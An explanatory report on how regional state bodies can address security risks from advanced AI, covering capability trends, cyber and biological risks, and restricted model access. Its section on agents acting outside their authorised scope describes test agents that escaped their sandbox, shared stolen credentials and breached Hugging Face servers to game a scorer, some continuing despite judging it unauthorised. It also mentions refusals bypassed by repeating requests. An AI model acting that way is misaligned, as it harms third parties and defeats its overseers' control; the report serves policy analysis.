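# Regional cooperation between states on the security risks of advanced AI

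## What are regional security arrangements, and why does advanced AI concern them?

A regional security arrangement is a standing body, treaty or regular meeting through which the states of one region deal with shared security matters. Examples include the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the European Union (EU), the African Union (AU), and the Regional Forum of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Their founders had armies, borders and trade in mind. Advanced AI concerns these bodies because companies in two countries build most of the leading systems, but the systems can cause harm wherever people use them, including in states with no say over their design.

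### The systems and the companies that build them

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, including agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose systems as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model may draft a contract and look for security holes in a bank's software. The report also describes these capabilities as "jagged", because a system that answers expert-level science questions may miscount the objects in a photograph.

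A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are American examples, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese ones. The cutoff for "near" is a matter of choice. SB 53, a 2025 California law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used that threshold to decide which jurisdictions host no frontier developer. France and Canada were borderline, but both were counted as hosting none because outside estimates put the computing power used to train Mistral AI's and Cohere's general-purpose models below the threshold. The threshold is only a rough guide to capability, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come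 from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

The hardware is just as concentrated. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries, according to figures from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A middle power, meaning a state with economic or diplomatic weight but no top-tier frontier developer, has to govern systems that foreign companies build and to which the US government can restrict access.

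### How fast the systems are changing

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is the "time horizon", which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The 50% time horizon is a measure of difficulty: the length of task, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent works alone for two hours, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

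METR (2026) published these values in January 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

Estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles depend on the starting year. METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UN's scientific panel estimated four to seven months. Even the slower rates are fast compared with diplomacy. If the trend holds through a two-year negotiation, the horizon would grow to about 13 times its initial length with a doubling time of 196 days, and nearly 50 times with one of 131 days.

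The rate at which time horizons grow deserves more trust than any single estimate of a model's horizon. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 for the same model when METR changed its set of tasks. In May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

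The AI critic Gary Marcus (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*) objects that the chart sets a low bar, a 50% success rate, and covers only software tasks. METR concedes the second point and adds that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. OpenAI's figures also suggest that the benchmark overstates performance on real work. In November 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) put its agents' unaided success rate at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the agents succeed half the time only on research tasks of a few hours or less, well short of the benchmark. But both rates had at least doubled since March, when they were 23% and 13%.

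That same month, METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations (structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do), its staff found none of the designs useful.

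### Four kinds of regional arrangement

Regional bodies differ most in what their members owe one another.

NATO is a defence alliance of 32 states. In Article 5 of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, its members agree to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, though each decides for itself what help is necessary. Article 4 lets any member call for consultations when it feels threatened. These duties bind governments, and NATO has no power to make law for companies.

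The EU does have that power, because its 27 members have given common institutions the authority to pass laws that courts enforce against governments and firms. The EU used this authority in its AI Act of 2024 to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so EU law is strongest in regulating the market and much weaker in governing the work of defence ministries and intelligence services.

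A security forum is a regional arrangement for dialogue that includes rivals and carries no duty of mutual defence. The ASEAN Regional Forum, which ASEAN convened in 1994, now has 27 participants, including the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and both Koreas. Participants have few obligations to one another beyond attending and talking, but the forum is useful because it brings these states together.

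The African Union is a general political organisation whose 55 members elect 15 of their number to a Peace and Security Council. The Council can send peace missions and impose sanctions after a coup, and all members have agreed to carry out its decisions. This is a much heavier commitment than the ASEAN forum requires, but it applies to governments, and the AU has nothing like the EU's power over companies.

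The leading developers of frontier AI are based in the United States and China. The United States belongs to NATO, and both countries take part in the ASEAN Regional Forum, but neither belongs to the EU or the AU. The EU is the only one of the four bodies that can bind companies by law, but none of its member states is home to a leading developer. The ASEAN Regional Forum is the only one that includes both countries, and it cannot impose binding rules on anyone.

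### How they decide, and what they produce

Most of these bodies use some form of consensus, in which a decision passes only if no member objects. This is slightly easier to reach than unanimity, because a doubtful government can stay silent instead of voting in favour. NATO and the ASEAN Regional Forum use consensus for all important decisions. The EU passes most of its laws by a weighted majority but needs unanimity for most of its foreign and security policy, and the AU's Peace and Security Council can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Consensus protects small states and keeps rivals participating, but it delays decisions.

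Non-interference is the principle that states stay out of one another's internal affairs. ASEAN's founders wrote it into their Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in 1976, and it still shapes what members feel able to ask of one another. A request to see how a neighbour guards its data centres, or what its security services do with an AI model, could easily count as interference. The African Union also bars its members from interfering in one another's affairs, but its founding act gives the Union itself a right to intervene in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Nothing an AI system has done so far comes close to that threshold.

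Where governments cannot agree on binding rules, they usually produce soft law, meaning declarations, guidelines and codes that express a commitment without creating a legal duty. Most AI policy outside the two leading countries takes this form. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the individual provisions of AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Governments can adopt and revise soft law quickly, which is useful when the technology changes within months. Some practitioners whom Schwab and colleagues cite expect voluntary commitments to develop over time into shared standards that companies have to follow in practice. Until that happens, a developer can disregard the commitments without legal penalty.

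A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information, notice or visits meant to reduce the risk that states misread one another. In the classic case, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead. A neighbour who saw tanks moving would then know it was an exercise, and no state had to give up any troops. The actions of AI agents can be similarly hard to interpret. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a public body that evaluates advanced AI, disclosed nineteen cases in which agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A government that finds such an agent in its networks has to work out whether it is a laboratory's mistake or a rival's attack, and a prompt call from the country where the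 test took place would help a great deal.

### Between national law and the United Nations

The UN Charter, the founding treaty of the United Nations, gives regional bodies a recognised place. Under Article 52, in United Nations' *Chapter VIII*, states may form regional arrangements for matters of peace and security that are "appropriate for regional action", provided that they act consistently with the UN's purposes. Members should try to settle local disputes there before they go to the Security Council. Article 53 sets the limit: regional bodies may take no enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. Under Article 54 they must keep the Council informed of what they do and what they plan. (NATO's promise of mutual defence rests on a different provision, the right of collective self-defence in Article 51.)

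States in a region can test AI models together, share warnings or open a hotline without anyone's permission. Coercive measures, at least those involving force, need approval from the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any measure aimed at their own developers.

Regional action is a middle option between national regulation, which can bind companies but only within a country's borders, and the UN, which includes all countries but has barely begun to address AI. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution 79/325, and all 193 member states met in its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States took part only at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the session, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.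 The Dialogue's mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Whether the regional level is the right one

One argument for regional cooperation is that neighbouring countries often share electricity grids, undersea cables and payment systems, so an attack or failure in one can spread to the next before anyone has contacted the United Nations. Their officials also already have contacts with one another. This may matter more than it seems, because researchers at Chatham House, a London institute, expect meaningful global coordination to become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can support it, as Schwab and colleagues report. Agreement should also be easier to reach among ASEAN's 11 members or the AU's 55 than among the UN's 193. Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise made a similar case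 in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026, arguing that global talks had largely stalled and that bodies such as ASEAN were better at building trust. However, her argument is about markets and competitiveness, and it may apply less well to security because governments guard security information far more closely than trade rules.

The case against regional action is that the most important decisions are made elsewhere. A region without a frontier developer cannot inspect a model during training or order a company to stop. Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues set out to test, argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic imperative, and that the EU's enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Regional rules may also diverge. The twenty jurisdictions address much the same subjects,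 but with very different legal force, and the terms that trigger a developer's duties under California's law, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law. A company that faces several such regimes may report the same event differently in each, or leave a small market. Leicht does think these states can usefully govern how AI is deployed. On that view, the value of regional action depends on how much of the danger a region can deal with once a model has left its developer.

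## How do rising AI capabilities create risks that neighbouring states share?

How much a region can do about a dangerous AI system depends on how the harm arrives. Four routes matter most between neighbours: cyber attacks through shared networks, suppliers and banks; biological misuse that starts an outbreak; AI agents that act outside their authorised scope on systems abroad; and military AI that leaves rivals less time to decide. The evidence is uneven. Government testers have measured cyber capability many times, and investigators have documented one large agent incident almost hour by hour. For biology, there is only one randomised trial, and the models it tested are now a year old. Most expert writing on AI in a nuclear crisis relies on argument rather than data.

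### Cyber attacks through shared networks, suppliers and banks

Cyberattacks were spreading between countries through shared banks and software suppliers well before AI could help attackers. In 2016 thieves who had broken into the network of Bangladesh's central bank sent false payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use, and moved $81 million into accounts in the Philippines. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and halted port terminals that the Danish company Maersk ran on several continents.

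Attacks like these consist of many smaller steps. Attackers gain access to one machine, map the network around it, steal passwords, use them to reach other machines, and repeat this until they control the important servers. Skilled people need days or weeks to complete all the steps. Few people have these skills, which has protected many badly defended networks. The more steps an AI model can complete without skilled people, the less their scarcity protects those networks.

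The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test of this called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI gives the model initial access to the network, instructions to attack it, and up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

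AISI then tested a later checkpoint (a snapshot from further training) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. The checkpoint also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network. This improvement came without a product launch, so a government that watches only for launches would have missed it.

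Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network because they have no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access. Results for a newer model suggest that good defences still work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI's September 2026 flagship could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but its attacks did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% for evading detection, about the same as its predecessor's 51%. The danger is greatest for states whose hospitals, utilities and ministries run networks like those AISI simulated, and for any better-defended neighbour that trusts a connection to them.

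The pace of improvement is harder to measure than the current level of capability. AISI also uses a separate set of shorter hacking tasks to calculate a time horizon like METR's, but for an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether this is a new trend or a one-off jump, and it can no longer use these tasks to find out, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

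Some specialists think the alarm about AI cyber capabilities is excessive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that current capabilities follow a long-standing trend rather than marking an unexpected jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Both are reasons to doubt that Mythos is exceptional, but they do not make a region safer, because an ability that two companies reached within weeks of each other is likely to spread.

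AI capabilities spread mainly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. They performed about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times. An attempt at the 32-step cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made much less progress.

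AISI warns that the gap between open and closed models does not predict whether open models will repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If they did so with the same delay, models that capable could become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the newer closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the 32-step attack.

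There is less evidence from real attacks than from tests. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies that indicate criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools to assist their operations, but such assistance falls short of a model running a criminal attack from start to finish.

### Biological misuse and outbreaks

To cause an outbreak on purpose, a person has to choose a pathogen, obtain or build it, grow it, keep it viable and release it. A general-purpose AI model can explain published science and help someone work out why an experiment failed, but it cannot supply manual skill or a laboratory. If the attempt succeeds, neighbouring states are usually among the first to suffer. The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in late 2013 crossed land borders into Liberia and Sierra Leone within months, and the three countries together recorded more than 11,000 deaths.

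It is hard to establish whether AI help changes what a beginner can do in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues published the only randomised trial on this question in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet without them, and set both groups laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The groups did not differ significantly, with 5.2% of the AI group completing the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the other group. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62.

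The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and developers had already become more cautious. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic went further in its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

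These findings conflict less than they seem to. The trial measured how well beginners did hands-on work. Anthropic was assessing help to people who already have money and expertise, to decide how much protection to add. "We cannot rule it out" is reason enough to add protection, but it does not show that the danger exists. The trial does not cover experts or models a year newer. No comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared, so a health ministry has to plan without knowing how much AI has raised the odds of a deliberate outbreak.

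### AI agents that act outside their authorised scope

Cyber attacks and biological misuse involve a person who intends harm, but AI agents can also cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, they did this to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers around the world.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the worst the models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. But all of them could reach Artifactory, an internal store they installed software from. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an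 internal research model, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and those that were stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI gives the sequence in its technical report:

- On 8 July agents began leaving messages for one another in the names of folders in Artifactory. Through flaws in the same service, agents reached the public internet.
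- On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others.
- From 11 to 13 July agents combined those credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

No person told the agents to do any of this. Two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others.

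Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they dismissed this method in their written reasoning because they assumed the scoring program would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued with it.

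The investigation can support only limited conclusions. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their data lacked some of the agents' communication, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They did not set out to confirm OpenAI's own report. OpenAI stresses that customers never had access to the main model. It also reports, from its own measurements, that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls of its ChatGPT product.

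Other governments may be most troubled by how long it took to find out who was responsible. On 27 June a monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network, but its on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that this was one of several signals the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and after an alert about a separate attack on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

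Both companies had capable security teams and already dealt with each other, which made the attack easier to trace. If the target had been a power utility in a country with no link to OpenAI, it would have seen hostile traffic from unrelated servers, since the agents used another cloud customer's application as a relay. Its government might well have suspected a neighbour's intelligence service. Investigating the attack would also have been difficult. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the leading commercial models refused to help because the work resembled hacking, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The defenders therefore needed an open-weight model, although such models also spread attack skills.

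Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and its operators cannot readily stop or correct it. The July incident fully met the first condition but only partly met the second. OpenAI could stop the test runs, and began doing so soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July, but until then the people who could have stopped them did not understand what was happening.

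### Military AI and the time to decide

An army that uses software to sort warnings and propose targets can act faster than one that relies on staff officers. Its rival has to assume that an attack could come sooner, so it speeds up its own procedures. Each side then has less time to check whether an alarm is real. Neighbours already have little time, because a missile fired across a shared border arrives within minutes.

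Governments have done less than this account suggests. The best regional example is the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed. Abdul Rahman (2025), in *AI in Defence*, describes it as the two countries' first drone war. Both used drone swarms and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, to overwhelm air defences and strike across the border without pilots. Deepfake videos circulated during the fighting. He calls the drones AI-powered but does not say how autonomous they were, and he gives no example of software shortening either government's decision-making.

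He infers two dangers from the case. Strikes that risk no pilot are easier to order, so they may become frequent, and one may set off a larger fight than anyone wanted. Fake videos may also persuade a government that the other side is preparing something worse. Both dangers are plausible, and the deepfakes at least are documented, but that conflict did not become the nuclear crisis he warns of.

The argument about nuclear decisions rests on reasoning and a few precedents. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that faster warfare could tempt governments to let AI systems decide on a nuclear launch. Several nuclear states have given assurances against this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep their word, especially a weaker state that fears losing its ability to retaliate. They cite the Soviet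 "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. They add that after a hidden cyber attack, a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised. The Hugging Face incident makes it easier to imagine a stray agent causing the same confusion by accident.

Rendall and colleagues also report counterarguments. AI might be less prone than frightened officials to misreading an opponent, and it could help to monitor arms control agreements. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat attempts to use AI for a disarming first strike. Rendall and colleagues answer that a government may still be quick to fire if it merely fears such a strike.

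A "hyperwar", which AI systems trigger or fight at a speed humans cannot follow, is even further from anything on record. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) includes this scenario in its summary of a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa, where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered possible futures. The scenario assumes two or more superintelligent systems that their owners can control, and no such systems exist. It is useful for checking whether a crisis plan would work in a much faster war, but it should not count as evidence that such a war is coming.

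### When one state's safety depends on its neighbour's spending

A government that accepts that some of these risks are real must still decide whether protection is worth the money when a careless neighbour can undo it. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003). In their leading example, an airline that checks all its own bags can still lose an aircraft to a bag transferred from an airline that does not.

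The same reasoning works for two neighbouring states with connected networks. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

- Protection costs a state c = 15 and stops every direct attack.
- A successful attack costs the state L = 100.
- An unprotected state suffers a direct hit with probability p = 0.2.
- An unprotected neighbour passes on harm with probability q = 0.5, and a state's own protection does not stop this, because the harm arrives over a connection it trusts.

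The two dangers are independent, and suffering both does no more damage than suffering one. If neither state protects itself, each escapes both dangers with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so its expected cost is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If only one state protects itself, it pays 15 and still faces the danger from its neighbour, so its expected cost is 15 + 0.5 × 100 = 65. The unprotected neighbour faces only direct attacks, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Each cell gives state A's expected cost, then state B's.

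| | B protects | B does not protect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A protects | 15, 15 | 65, 20 |
| A does not protect | 20, 65 | 60, 60 |

If B protects, A does better to protect too, with an expected loss of 15 instead of 20. If B does not, A does better to save its money, with an expected loss of 60 instead of 65. There are therefore two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. Either both states protect and pay 15 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 60. Protection prevents expected damage of pL = 20 when the neighbour also protects, but only p(1 − q)L = 10 when it does not, because half the time the harm would have arrived from the neighbour anyway. Since protection costs 15, a state gains from it only if its neighbour protects too.

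In this case, each state needs a convincing reason to believe that the other will protect itself, not a subsidy or a threat. An inspection or a shared test could provide that reason.

If protection instead costs the poorer state 25, perhaps because it has to hire scarce specialists from abroad, it will not protect itself even when its neighbour does, because it would rather accept an expected loss of 20. The richer state can foresee this. It would lose 65 by protecting alone, so it does not protect itself either, and both lose 60.

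The richer state can change this by agreeing to pay the poorer one 6 if it protects itself. The poorer state's cost of protection falls to 19, just under the 20 it would lose by doing nothing. The richer state's total cost is 15 + 6 = 21, compared with 20 + 6 = 26 if it dropped its own protection but still owed the transfer. Joint protection is now an equilibrium, and each state is about 40 better off than before. The richer state has to commit the money in advance, because it would gain by keeping the 6 once its neighbour had protected itself.

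It is also still possible that neither state protects itself, since each will hold back if it expects the other to. A transfer of more than 15 would prevent this, because the poorer state would then protect itself whatever its neighbour did. With a transfer of 16, the richer state pays 31 in total, still about half of what it loses when neither state protects itself.

More capable AI could make two neighbouring states either more or less likely to protect themselves without an agreement. If it raises only the chance of a direct hit, from 0.2 to 0.4, protecting alone prevents damage of 20. That exceeds the original price of 15, so both states will protect themselves without an agreement. If AI also makes attacks spread more easily, so that q rises to 0.7, protecting alone prevents damage of only 12 and is no longer worth the price. AI models that can carry out dozens of linked steps across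 a network may well raise both q and the chance of a direct hit. States in a region can also lower q directly, by separating their networks or checking traffic from a neighbour. With the original numbers, protecting alone is worth the price once q falls below 0.25.

The model leaves out that real attackers choose their targets, so a state that hardens its networks may push them towards its neighbour. It also leaves out that protection is partial, hard to observe and slow to build, and that harm can pass through a third country or a supplier outside the region. States deal with one another repeatedly, which makes their promises more believable than in a single round. The model also assumes that neither government wants the other to be weak, which may be roughly true within the EU but is plainly false between India and Pakistan.

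### Which risks are regional and which are global

The interdependent-security model fits cyber attacks best and infectious disease fairly well, because in both cases one state's weakness exposes its neighbours. It does not fit military AI, where a rival's added protection may look like preparation for an attack. Yet military AI is the most regional of the four risks, because the danger lies between particular pairs of states. Those states can reduce it without a frontier developer's permission, by giving notice of drone flights or agreeing limits on what software may decide. The rivalry between the United States and China is the large exception, since a war between them would not stay in one region.

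Neighbouring states can control only part of their cyber risk. The attack tools come from a global market, and no regional body can recall an open-weight model after its release. But states in the region can improve the security of weak hospital networks, shared payment systems and suppliers that serve several ministries. The evidence so far suggests that good defences still work, so spending on them should provide real protection, at least against 2026 models.

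Regional measures help most early in a disease outbreak, when neighbouring states can detect a cluster, close a border crossing or share laboratories. An airborne pathogen will spread beyond the region within weeks, as COVID-19 did. Developers control AI-specific safeguards, such as a model's refusal to help with dangerous work, and buyers can evade controls on mail-order genetic material if suppliers elsewhere ignore them.

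The risk from AI agents that stray beyond their developers' control does not depend on geography. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed exposed credentials regardless of distance. Any warning has to come from the developer or its government. Neighbouring states can only make it easier to send, by offering one shared contact point instead of a separate one for each state.

The most extreme risk is a system so capable that nobody could stop it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that avoiding the most catastrophic risks will probably require cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies, which in practice means mainly the United States and China. If those two are unwilling, they suggest, other governments can prepare an agreement for them to join later. A regional body can do this preparation, but its members would remain exposed until both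 governments signed.

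## What follows when the most capable systems are controlled from outside the region?

In the spring and summer of 2026, Anthropic and then the US government decided which foreign organisations could use some of the most capable hacking models. Releasing a capable AI system only to approved users, organisations or countries is called restricted access. Governments in a region without a frontier developer have to ask how much protection the region's defenders lose while they wait for approval, and what those governments could offer or withhold to shorten the wait.

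### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally. It let organisations that run or maintain important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco, use the model for defensive work only. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* says the programme aims to give the defenders of critical infrastructure "a head start". About 50 partners took part at first, most of them American companies.

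The European Commission, the EU's executive body, spent most of the next two months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. By 4 May it had secured only a technical briefing, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). About a week later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that weeks of effort had not secured access, as The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered a cyber version of GPT-5.5 to the Commission, European governments and businesses. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* adds that Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It also reports that Regnier said the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement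 powers under the AI Act began in August.

Anthropic would probably need the US government's approval to give the EU access to its Mythos model, a person familiar with the talks said before Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May, according to Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Days later, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency would join Project Glasswing. When ENISA could start work then depended partly on Europe, because the two sides first had to agree on how the agency would keep its access secure, as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explained.

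On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. They included operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic did not name them, but TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 countries that a single source gave the Financial Times. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The list is incomplete, but it contains no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

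Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control directive covering two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The directive did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners could keep using it.

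The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the more sensitive model, was still limited to selected US organisations while Anthropic continued to discuss access for international Glasswing partners with the government, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

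OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes these partners as approved US firms, which would have excluded OpenAI's customers abroad.

Access has since become more routine. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a three-tier verification programme through which security teams can apply to use models including Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members move into a tier for specialised access. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and the US Commerce Department can restore the controls, a right it reserved in its letter of 30 June, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

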